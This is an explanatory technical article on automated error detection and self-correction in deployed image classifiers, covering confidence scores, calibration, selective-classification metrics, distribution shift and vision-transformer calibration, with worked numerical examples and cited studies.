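# Automated error detection and self-correction in deployed AI systems

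## How a deployed system could correct itself

Deployed AI systems make errors, and in daily use no one supplies the correct answers to check them against. Automated error detection means trying to find these errors from the system's own computations. In self-correction, the system also responds without human approval, by withholding the doubtful answer, giving a different one or changing its own parameters. Engineers have tried this with language models, robots and medical software. The most precise evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Each picture has one true class, so researchers can count the errors.

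A classifier might sort 1,000 pictures a day and get 800 right. It misclassifies the other 200, meaning that it predicts a class other than the true one. The operator receives all 1,000 answers in the same format, with nothing marking the 200 errors. To correct itself, the system would have to find a large share of the errors and do something useful about them, while leaving most of the 800 correct answers alone.

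### How a classifier arrives at an answer

Most classifiers work in two stages. A large network turns the picture into a list of numbers, the feature vector, and a small final layer, the head, turns that vector into one score per class. These scores, the logits, can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one. For a class c with logit z_c, the probability is

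p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all classes. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers "cat", and 0.67 is its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard confidence score. Nothing in the formula guarantees that 67 of every 100 answers with this score are right; whether they are is a question of calibration. The probabilities also add up to one whatever the picture shows, so a photograph of a house number still comes out as some animal.

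A vision transformer (ViT) is one kind of network for the first stage. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, which has 768 numbers in ViT-Base. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector to record where the patch was in the picture. It also puts an extra vector, called the class token, at the front of the sequence, which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture.

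All 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, self-attention computes a set of weights for each vector over all the vectors and mixes their contents in those proportions, so a patch showing an ear can draw on a patch showing a tail on the far side of the picture. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the head, which is a single linear layer in the finished classifier, takes only the class token as input. Everything ViT-Base has extracted from the picture reaches the answer through that token's 768 numbers. The best of the 2020 models, a larger one, scored 88.55% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, so it misclassified about one picture in nine.

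### Why the right answers are missing

A label is the true answer for an input, supplied from outside the model. Training uses many labels; ImageNet, for example, has 1.3 million labelled pictures. After release, labels become scarcer or arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". In card fraud, it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation and found that labels typically took 24 to 72 hours to arrive for a ward deterioration model, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic model.

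In other settings, labels exist only if an expert makes them. Hospitals check radiology software against labels that require laborious annotation by radiologists, according to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that once software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals lose the discrepancy audits that revealed reporting errors. They suggest that radiologists keep reading a random sample. A system's output can also change the label. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes this problem in clinical settings, where a warning that leads to treatment may prevent the event it predicted and then look like a false alarm in the record.

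Missing labels matter more because the data can change after deployment. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) defines its main forms, where x is the input and y is the true class. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the relation P(y|x) holds, as when a factory installs a new camera. Under label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while each class looks the same as before, as when foxes become more common but their appearance doesn't change. Under concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same picture may need a different label, for instance because the factory has tightened its definition of a defect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) adds inputs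 that belong to none of the known classes. In its example, a classifier that separates apes from bears might meet an ape of an unfamiliar breed, which still belongs to a known class, or a meerkat, which belongs to neither.

Such shifts reduce performance even when the model is unchanged. In Kopanitsa's study, the models, the definitions of their input features and their decision thresholds stayed fixed, but more of the expected inputs were missing when the models ran. The imaging system's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, fell from 0.86 before deployment to 0.79 after the first six months of use. The ward system's fell from 0.82 to 0.78. This evidence is observational and comes from one organisation, though performance fell in all four systems.

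Labels that arrive late are a poor way to correct a model's errors. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model continuously on a stream of images and delayed the labels by a set number of steps. On one large dataset, accuracy was 20.2% with immediate labels and 11.7% with labels 100 steps late. A delay of only ten steps lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, about half the drop seen at 100 steps.

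### The closed loop

Correction without people is attractive because human correction can be slow and there are too few people to do it. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that a correction can take weeks to months in regulated manufacturing, partly because the quality engineers who see a model's errors every day are not the engineers who can retrain it. Nash and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the United Kingdom and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report.

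In a closed loop, a system evaluates its own output, and the result triggers a correction without human involvement. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "fox" with a confidence of 0.41. A detector compares this confidence with a threshold of, say, 0.5 and flags the prediction because it falls below. The system then responds to the flag, perhaps by running a second analysis that returns "dog". It may also update its weights so that it labels similar pictures "dog" in future. Finally, a monitor tracks whether the whole system is getting better or worse.

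*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes a general model from software engineering, in which a managing system monitors a managed system, analyses what it finds, and plans and executes changes, drawing on shared knowledge. Rauba and colleagues build a machine-learning version that consists of monitoring, diagnosis, adaptation and testing. They argue that automatic retraining without a diagnosis is guesswork, because different causes of decline call for different repairs. However, their formal definition requires the monitor to receive inputs together with their true outcomes, or labels. They acknowledge that labels often arrive late, but the picture classifier has to work without them.

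Robots are better placed than image classifiers to correct their own errors, because a robot's error can show up in its later inputs. A dropped cup is visible in the next camera image, but labelling a fox "dog" does not change any image the classifier receives afterwards. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a design in which a separate model checks after each stage of a task whether the robot has reached its sub-goal, and starts a recovery routine if it has not.

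### Abstaining, replacing and updating

Self-correction covers actions with very different consequences. The mildest is to abstain. In selective classification, the system answers when its confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise gives no answer. Suppose the detector flags 150 of the day's 1,000 pictures, including 90 the system would have gotten wrong and 60 it would have gotten right. The system now answers 850 pictures and gets 740 right, so its accuracy on answered pictures rises from 80% to 87%. However, it gives 60 fewer right answers, and someone else has to handle the 150 flagged pictures.

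Replacing the answer is more ambitious. If the system gives each of the same 150 pictures a new class, it makes the 60 right answers wrong, so accuracy improves only if it finds the true class for more than 60 of the 90 wrong ones. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) describes a pipeline that limits this risk by rarely changing answers. One helper model uses the classifier's probabilities to predict whether the answer is wrong. Another predicts whether the error crosses a major boundary, such as the one between cats and dogs or between benign and malignant. The pipeline changes the answer only if both predictions are positive, and it then chooses the most likely class on the other side of the boundary. It uses no labels in operation, although both helpers were trained on labelled examples.

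The pipeline raised the number of correct answers on 18,500 pictures of pets from 14,220 to 14,363, or from 76.9% to 77.6%. On 1,512 images of skin lesions, it raised accuracy from 79.2% to 83.5%. It cut the number of benign lesions classed as malignant from 153 to 75, but the number of malignant lesions classed as benign, the more dangerous mistake, rose from 67 to 70.

Updating the model means changing its weights or a store of examples that it consults. It is the only one of these actions that directly affects later cases. After an abstention or a replacement, the same classifier will make the same mistakes on later pictures, unless the operator trains it on the stored answers or the answers have altered events in the world. An update applies to every later picture, including those the old model would have classified correctly. In the industrial inspection system from *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop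 Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, an engineer's short review session also cleared a false alarm on images that were not part of the session. A mistaken edit by an automatic judge could spread to other images in the same way.

### Why not give the right answer first?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a language model would produce a wrong answer if the information inside it is enough to show that the answer is wrong. The question applies equally to classifiers.

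A system can doubt its answer without knowing a better one. Suppose an image classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.40 for fox, 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for cat. If those probabilities are accurate, "fox" will be wrong 60% of the time, but "dog" would be wrong 65% of the time. The system therefore has a reason to abstain but not to switch to another answer. To find a better answer, it has to use something that it did not use for the original one.

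To correct itself, a deployed system might use information that the model computed and then discarded. Shin and Kim (2026) note in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that maximum softmax probability (MSP) reduces the whole feature vector to one number. In a ViT-Base model, the feature vector has 768 dimensions, but for any given picture, small changes to it affect MSP along only one direction, to a first approximation. The other 767 directions could hold further evidence about errors. How much useful evidence they hold has to be measured, and evidence that an answer is wrong may not show which answer is right.

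A system could also use extra computation to check its answers. For some tasks, checking a proposed answer is easier than producing one, as *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) observes. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) uses a detector that reads the internal activations of a model for images and text, estimates the probability of a counting error, and asks for a second attempt when the estimate is high. But a second attempt can also ruin a good answer. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, to review its answers to common-sense questions. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the true labels determined which answers to leave alone, but one round of review without the labels lowered it to 38.1%. An ordinary image classifier makes a single pass and has no such review. In *Metacognitive Artificial Intelligence in Vision Foundation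 Models*, Rifat, Sayyed and colleagues (2025) judged that self-reflection in large vision models was still at an early stage.

The improvement might also come from outside evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor, a barcode on the part or a laboratory test result. In that case, the first answer was worse because the model did not have this evidence. The system loses some autonomy, because the loop can correct only cases where such evidence is available.

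### Four premises

The case for letting a system correct itself without people rests on four premises:

1. Errors leave a usable signal.
2. The system can replace a detected error with something better.
3. Learning from such corrections keeps improving the model.
4. If the loop goes wrong, a monitor reveals it without labels.

A system needs only the usable signal to abstain. To replace an answer, it also needs a better one. A system that updates itself indefinitely needs all four, so evidence for a modest form of self-correction does not automatically apply to an ambitious one.

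The signal is usable only if right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones, even under distribution shift. Confident errors are the hardest to catch because they pass the threshold. As in the example of the 150 flagged pictures, replacing flagged answers helps only if it corrects more wrong answers than it loses right ones.

Rauba and colleagues state the premise that retraining helps as an inequality: on the new data, the retrained model must have a lower expected loss than the old one. In their counterexample, a faulty sensor corrupts 80% of the labels in one batch, and retraining on that batch is worse than keeping the old model. A model that learns from its own answers faces a related danger. If it mistakes foxes for dogs, it will label new foxes as dogs too, and then train on those wrong labels.

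Monitoring is the safeguard for the other methods, but it is limited by the same lack of labels that made self-correction attractive. If the classifier slips from 800 right answers a day to 700, the operator still receives 1,000 answers and, without labels, cannot directly count the wrong ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers a way to detect such a decline with statistical guarantees, but they hold only under certain assumptions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier whose decline was hard to detect. Tests on the most predictive inputs detected no shift. An alarm based on labels went off soon after the decline began if the labels arrived instantly, but with realistic delays of months to years, it never went off before the simulation ended.

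## What it takes to tell wrong answers from right ones

Autonomous correction first requires a usable signal that an answer is wrong. For a classifier, that depends on how well its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A classifier can rank its answers well even when its scores are inaccurate as probabilities, and the reverse is also possible.

A confidence score is a function g that gives each input x a number g(x). The number need not be a probability. A selective classifier answers when g(x) ≥ τ, its threshold. With K classes, MSP is

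g(x) = max_c p_c

so it always lies between 1/K and 1. It needs no extra computation, and more elaborate scores often fail to improve on it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, used it as their baseline because Jaeger and colleagues had found it hard to beat in a large comparison. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) reached a similar view of classifiers with a purpose-built abstention mechanism. Their advantage seemed to come from better training of the classifier itself, and not from the mechanism.

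### Calibration and ranking quality

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value t between 0 and 1, answers with confidence t are right in a share t of cases:

P(answer is right | g(x) = t) = t

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score departs from this. An engineer takes n labelled predictions and sorts them into bins by confidence, for example from 0.9 to 1.0. In each bin b, the engineer compares the share of right answers, acc_b, with the average confidence, conf_b. ECE is the average difference, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin:

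ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

If a bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and 85 of them are right, the difference between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. The result depends on how the predictions are binned, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out.

The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. A confidence score unrelated to correctness gets 0.5.

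Calibration helps predict how many answers are wrong, but finding them requires confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5, so the operator can expect about 200 errors in 1,000 pictures but can't tell from the scores which answers are wrong. Another classifier gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since its answers at 0.98 are never right, but a threshold between the two values catches every error.

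### Ten predictions

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to repair calibration after training. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and lowers the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Engineers choose the temperature on a small labelled set so that confidence matches accuracy. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answers and the accuracy do not change. Pitassi and Zemel (2024) point out that popular recalibration methods like this one have only one or a few parameters and work on the model's outputs, which hold less information than its features.

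A classifier sorts ten pictures into cats and dogs and gets eight right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident, before and after scaling with T = 1.5.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| MSP at T = 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

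The average confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.80, which is the classifier's accuracy. With all ten predictions in one bin, ECE drops from 0.07 to less than 0.01. The order of the predictions stays the same.

If the two errors rank ninth and tenth out of ten, the system can answer the top eight pictures and get them all right, which is 100% accuracy at 80% coverage. If one error ranks in the top eight, accuracy at the same coverage is seven out of eight, or 87.5%. Scaling does not change either result.

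Scaling can appear to help when the threshold stays fixed. With τ = 0.80, the system answers eight pictures before scaling and six afterwards. If the stray error has the eighth-highest score, accuracy on the answered pictures rises from 87.5% to 100%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 on the original scores would have the same effect.

Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, but never when there are two. Rabanser and Papernot show this with two inputs, one with logits of −2, −3 and −3 and the other with logits of 0, −0.1 and −3. Raising T from 1 to 3 lowers the first input's confidence from 0.576 to 0.411 and the second's from 0.512 to 0.428, which reverses their order. The first input has two classes moderately behind its top class, and both gain a lot of probability when the temperature rises. The second has one class that was already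 almost level with the top class, so it had little left to gain.

### What each metric leaves out

The ten predictions also show how the common metrics differ. The table below compares three orderings, all with 80% accuracy and the same set of confidences.

| Ranks of the two errors | Accuracy at 80% coverage | AUROC | Precision-recall area | e-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th and 10th | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
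| 8th and 10th | 87.5% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.013 | 0.03 |
| 2nd and 10th | 87.5% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.172 | 0.09 |

Accuracy at a fixed coverage is the accuracy an operator with a fixed threshold gets. It is the same whether the single error ranks eighth or second, but the difference would matter a lot to an operator who wanted to answer only the four safest pictures.

AUROC depends on the whole order but not on the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that is wrong half the time can have the same AUROC as one that is wrong once in a hundred answers.

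The precision-recall area measures how well a detector finds errors by averaging its precision over the levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that the detector flags. The baseline depends on the error rate. Random flagging gives a precision of about 0.20 when the classifier is 80% accurate and 0.02 when it is 98% accurate, so a low area may reflect an accurate classifier with few errors to find.

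A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answered pictures, called the selective risk, against coverage. The area under it, AURC, averages the selective risk over all coverage levels. The excess area, e-AURC, is AURC minus the area for a perfect ordering of the same answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that both measures give too much weight to the most confident errors. In the ten-picture example, an error in second place makes the selective risk one half at 20% coverage, one third at 30% and one quarter at 40%. Moving the error from eighth place to second raises the number of right answers ranked below it from one to seven, but multiplies e-AURC by about 14.

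e-AURC still depends somewhat on accuracy, although researchers introduced it to remove that influence. For a large set of predictions with random confidence, e-AURC equals −a · ln(a), where a is the accuracy. That is 0.18 for a classifier with 80% accuracy and 0.05 for one with 95%, even though neither classifier's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Traub and colleagues propose the generalized risk instead: the share of all pictures, answered or not, that the system answers wrongly. AUGRC is the area under its curve. They derive a formula that connects it to accuracy and AUROC:

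AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is half the probability that, of two randomly drawn predictions, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. AUGRC falls whenever accuracy or the confidence ranking improves and the other stays the same. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the top three under AUGRC differed from the top three under the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) on five of the six datasets.

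AUGRC still combines accuracy with how well confidence ranks errors, and the two matter differently for self-correction. A classifier with 95% accuracy and random confidence scores 0.025, slightly better than the 0.03 of the ten-picture classifier whose errors rank eighth and tenth. The 95% classifier makes fewer undetected errors, but because its confidence is random, a closed loop could do nothing about the ones it makes. AUGRC also averages over coverage levels that no operator would choose, and Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area when some levels are irrelevant.

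An engineer needs labels to compute any of these metrics. In practice, engineers measure them on a labelled test set before release and rely on those results afterwards.

### The distance from a perfect ordering

A perfect ordering puts all the right answers first. If a classifier's accuracy on all inputs is a, the best accuracy it can reach at coverage c is therefore

best(a, c) = 1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

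Rabanser and Papernot define the selective-classification gap as the difference between this bound and the accuracy a system achieves at the same coverage. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures, the detector flagged 150, and the system got 740 of the other 850 right, or 87.1%. The bound at 85% coverage is 0.80 / 0.85, or 94.1%, so the gap is 7 percentage points. The gap averaged over all coverage levels equals e-AURC.

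They attribute the gap to five sources. The first is label ambiguity: some inputs do not determine their label, so even an ideal classifier gets some of them wrong. A limited model adds errors that a better one would avoid. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong selection of inputs. If r(x) is the probability that the classifier's answer to x is right, ranking error at coverage c is

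average r(x) over the best share c of inputs − average r(x) over the inputs the system answers

A finite sample makes measurements uncertain, including the choice of threshold. An engineer who uses 100 pictures to set a threshold for 80% coverage should expect the true coverage to be off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 10,000 pictures. Lastly, Rabanser and Papernot group distribution shift and imperfect training together as practical problems that add to the others.

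Rabanser and Papernot's theorem states that the gap is at most the sum of these terms, but the printed formula for the limited-model term is flawed. It gives zero for any classifier that puts every case in class 1, however inaccurate that is. Suppose only 20% of cases belong in class 1 and nothing in the input shows which. At 20% coverage, the bound is 100% and the actual accuracy is 20%, a gap of 80 points, but the printed formulas add up to only 20 points. The inequality holds if the limited-model term is the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier, as the paper describes it in words. The terms also interact, as they acknowledge, because a larger model often has better ranking too. The list is more useful as a guide to possible causes than as a way to divide up a measured gap, and the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

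### What recalibration changes

The experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and three convolutional networks, an older type of image model than the vision transformer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the full results. Each cell of the table shows the average gap, then ECE. A gap of 0.086 means accuracy averaged 8.6 percentage points below the bound.

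| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. It did the same on StanfordCars, a set of car photographs in 196 classes, where it cut the small network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.110 to 0.025 while the gap went from 0.176 to 0.177. Scaling doesn't change accuracy, so in these comparisons it could have changed the gap only by changing how confidence ranked the answers.

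Rabanser and Papernot also argue from theory that reorderings are rare, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weaker than the measurements, because two inputs swap ranks if their confidences cross anywhere between T = 1 and the chosen temperature, and with many classes this could affect many pairs. Rabanser and Papernot note that earlier studies did find small improvements in ranking from temperature scaling.

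Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap in every case. The networks tend to agree on easy pictures and disagree on hard ones, so averaging lowers confidence in doubtful answers relative to safe ones. Self-adaptive training, which changes the training targets of uncertain examples as training proceeds, helped less. These comparisons are harder to interpret than the one for temperature scaling because both methods can change accuracy, and the average gap, e-AURC, falls as accuracy rises even when the score is uninformative. The comparison between the small network and ResNet-18 has the same problem.

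Reordering answers by confidence helps only if the new order better separates right answers from wrong ones. Histogram binning replaces all confidences in a range with one value, so the system can only choose at random among the tied answers. Vector scaling fits separate adjustments for different classes, which can also change the order. Rabanser's thesis lists methods of both types among the ways to improve an ordering, but Rabanser and Papernot advise against using them for abstention, citing evidence that these methods consistently lower AUROC. They recommend scores that draw on more information, such as the disagreement within an ensemble or the network's internal features.

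The other experiments varied the difficulty of the data. Accuracy on the answered pictures fell further below the bound when Rabanser and Papernot selected pictures on which human labellers disagreed more. They found a similar pattern in a language model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, on a broad multiple-choice exam. Its average gap was 0.018 on the least contentious quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the most contentious.

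Distribution shift had a large effect as well. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, the average gap rose from 0.004 on clean pictures to 0.106 under the most severe level of artificial corruption, which included noise, blur and fog. The classifier made more errors on the corrupted pictures, and its confidence was less useful for detecting those errors. An operator who had measured the gap on clean pictures would have trusted the detector far too much.

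### Errors that confidence cannot single out

Even an excellent score would fail to identify some errors. Suppose that six out of ten people call the animal in a blurred picture a cat and four call it a dog. The dataset allows only one label per picture, and this picture is labeled "dog". A classifier that answers "cat" with 0.6 confidence has misclassified the picture by the usual definition, although it gave the most reasonable answer. A good score can put the picture near the bottom of the ranking, where the system will abstain. But among 100 such pictures, it cannot separate the 60 "cat" answers that match the label from the 40 that do not.

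This limits what we can learn about a detector from the gap. If every picture is equally ambiguous, so that each answer has an 80% chance of matching its label, no ordering can exceed 80% accuracy at any coverage. At 80% coverage the gap is 20 points, even though the ranking error is zero.

Ambiguity also makes confident errors harder to judge. Traub and colleagues compared two scores on CIFAR-10 and found that the most confident errors of each were on pictures that were highly ambiguous or incorrectly labeled. One score came with better accuracy and better ranking than the other but had the worse AURC, because a few of these pictures ranked near the top. They were only a handful of that score's 446 errors, so we can learn little from them about confident errors in general, but they show that some apparent failures of a detector are mistakes in the dataset. A system that changed those answers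 to match the incorrect labels would make them worse.

Even well-calibrated confidence can miss an error when a picture looks typical of the wrong class. Suppose a dog of a fox-like breed stands in long grass with its collar hidden, and the classifier answers "fox" with a confidence of 0.97. The answer is wrong, but if 97 of every 100 pictures that look like this one show foxes, the confidence is well calibrated. Even a perfect ranking by the probability of being right would put this answer near the top. Among 400 answers with a calibrated confidence of 0.97, about 12 are wrong, and any threshold below 0.97 accepts all of those errors.

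Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a dog "fox" with 0.97 confidence. How the error can be detected depends on whether the picture contains evidence that the classifier missed. The picture may show a detail that distinguishes the dog from a fox, such as the shape of the muzzle, which the classifier did not use because the grass and the red coat were enough to settle on "fox". The probability of being right, given everything in the picture, is then much lower than 0.97. The high confidence is a ranking error, and a score that used the detail could correct it. If the picture contains no such detail, no score computed from it can reveal the error, however much of the network the score draws on. Only an external check can, such as a second photograph from another angle or a reading from the dog's microchip.

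### Misclassified and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers also build detectors for inputs that differ from the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. It overlaps with detecting misclassifications, but its goal is to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

A classifier trained on summer photographs may correctly recognise a fox in deep snow, even though the picture is unfamiliar. If an unfamiliar picture belongs to none of the classifier's classes, every available answer is wrong. The classifier can also get familiar pictures wrong, especially when two classes look alike.

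Suppose that 150 of the day's 1,000 pictures are unfamiliar and that the classifier gets 100 of these right and 50 wrong. The other 150 errors are on familiar pictures. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags all 150 unfamiliar pictures and nothing else, so three quarters of the errors remain. The system answers on the other 850 pictures and gets 700 right, which raises its accuracy only from 80% to 82.4%. A perfect detector of misclassifications that flagged the same number of pictures would raise it to the bound of 94.1%.

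Many of these detectors fail because they measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training data. A picture halfway between "fox" and "dog" may be close to many training examples of both classes, so the detector treats it as familiar even though the answer is little better than a guess. The fox in the snow lies further away, so the detector flags it even though the answer is right.

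MSP can fail in the opposite direction, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a photograph of a house number produces logits of 9, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, MSP is above 0.99. That value reflects how much better "cat" fits than the alternatives, but MSP does not measure whether the picture resembles a cat, or any animal, closely enough to justify an answer.

Xia and Bouganis (2022) studied systems that have to catch both unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers on familiar ones. Across a range of large image datasets and convolutional networks, existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs did not consistently match a softmax baseline on this combined task. The paper's own method consistently matched or outperformed the baseline. It adds other information to the softmax score to help identify unfamiliar inputs while preserving the separation between right and wrong answers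 on familiar ones.

On a combined task, the result also depends on the mix of inputs. If half the test pictures belong to no known class, a detector of unfamiliar inputs will catch many errors and score well. In a factory where nearly every picture shows a familiar part, the same detector might catch almost none. The developer building a test set has to assume a mix, and the operator may not know the real one even after deployment.

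## How well the confidence of vision transformers matches their accuracy

Since 2021, researchers have found some vision transformers (ViTs) well calibrated, some underconfident and some overconfident. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern models that were trained differently. They matter for self-correction because an operator who sets a confidence threshold below which the model abstains usually assumes that a confidence of 0.90 will correspond to the same accuracy after deployment as in testing.

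### Good calibration in the first models

Neural networks had a reputation for overconfidence when vision transformers appeared. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, were poorly calibrated, and larger ones were often worse. If that trend had continued, confidence would have become less reliable as accuracy improved.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among the most accurate and best-calibrated models. Artificial corruptions such as blur and compression increased their error rate and expected calibration error (ECE), but their calibration worsened more slowly than that of other families.

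Larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary pictures but much more accurate. One large ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an expected calibration error of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. When Minderer and colleagues assigned penalties to wrong answers and to abstentions, the large model had a lower overall penalty at every setting they tried.

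They also showed that small differences in ECE can be misleading. When a bin holds few predictions, its accuracy can differ from its confidence by chance, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. For one family of convolutional networks, ECE either rose or fell with the error rate, depending on the number of bins. They used 100 bins, while most later studies used 15, so ECE values from different studies are not directly comparable.

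### Underconfident transformers

ECE ignores the direction of an error. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, therefore also computed a signed version:

signed ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · (acc_b − conf_b)

A positive value means the model is underconfident overall. On ImageNet, the value was positive for ViT-B/16 and for Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. It was negative for two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2.

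The transformers' low confidence was puzzling because it suggests that a picture lies close to a decision boundary, where a small change would flip the answer, yet transformers resist deliberately harmful changes better than convolutional networks do. To find out why, Kim and colleagues altered pictures in small steps, in a direction chosen to cause an error, and tracked the feature vector. In the convolutional networks it moved in a nearly straight line, but in the transformers it often curved at first and reached the boundary only after a long detour. When they first added random noise, which moved the picture out of the curved region, a much smaller change caused an error, so the boundary had been close, as the low confidence suggested.

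The experiment explains how a model can be both robust and underconfident. It is weaker evidence that the curvature causes the underconfidence, since the way these models were trained could have caused both.

### Ranking in 523 classifiers

Calibration alone does not identify which answers are wrong. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured both calibration and how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones in 523 ImageNet classifiers, using maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the confidence score. One ViT was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accurate on the most confident 80%. Out of 1,000 images, it could answer 470 with about 5 errors, or 800 with about 40. The additional 330 answers would contain about 35 errors, more than one in ten.

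No other type of model could answer more than 30% of the pictures at 99% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, did not reach 95% at any coverage, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. A small ViT with lower overall accuracy stayed above 95% at all coverages below 50%. An operator who always picks the more accurate model could therefore choose badly between model families. Minderer and colleagues' cost analysis suggests picking that way, but most of their comparisons were within a family.

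Galil and colleagues found that several training recipes produced ViTs with outstanding confidence scores while others did not, even with similar amounts of data. Some of the ViTs that were best at ranking their predictions by confidence had not been pretrained on a larger dataset. The researchers compared training settings but could not find what the successful recipes had in common. Across all types of model, distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs, improved confidence scores most reliably. It helped even when the imitated network had worse confidence scores than the one learning from it.

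Better-calibrated models were usually also better at ranking errors, but the correlation was moderate (−0.44 between ECE and AUROC). In XCiT, one family of transformers, models that ranked errors better tended to be worse calibrated.

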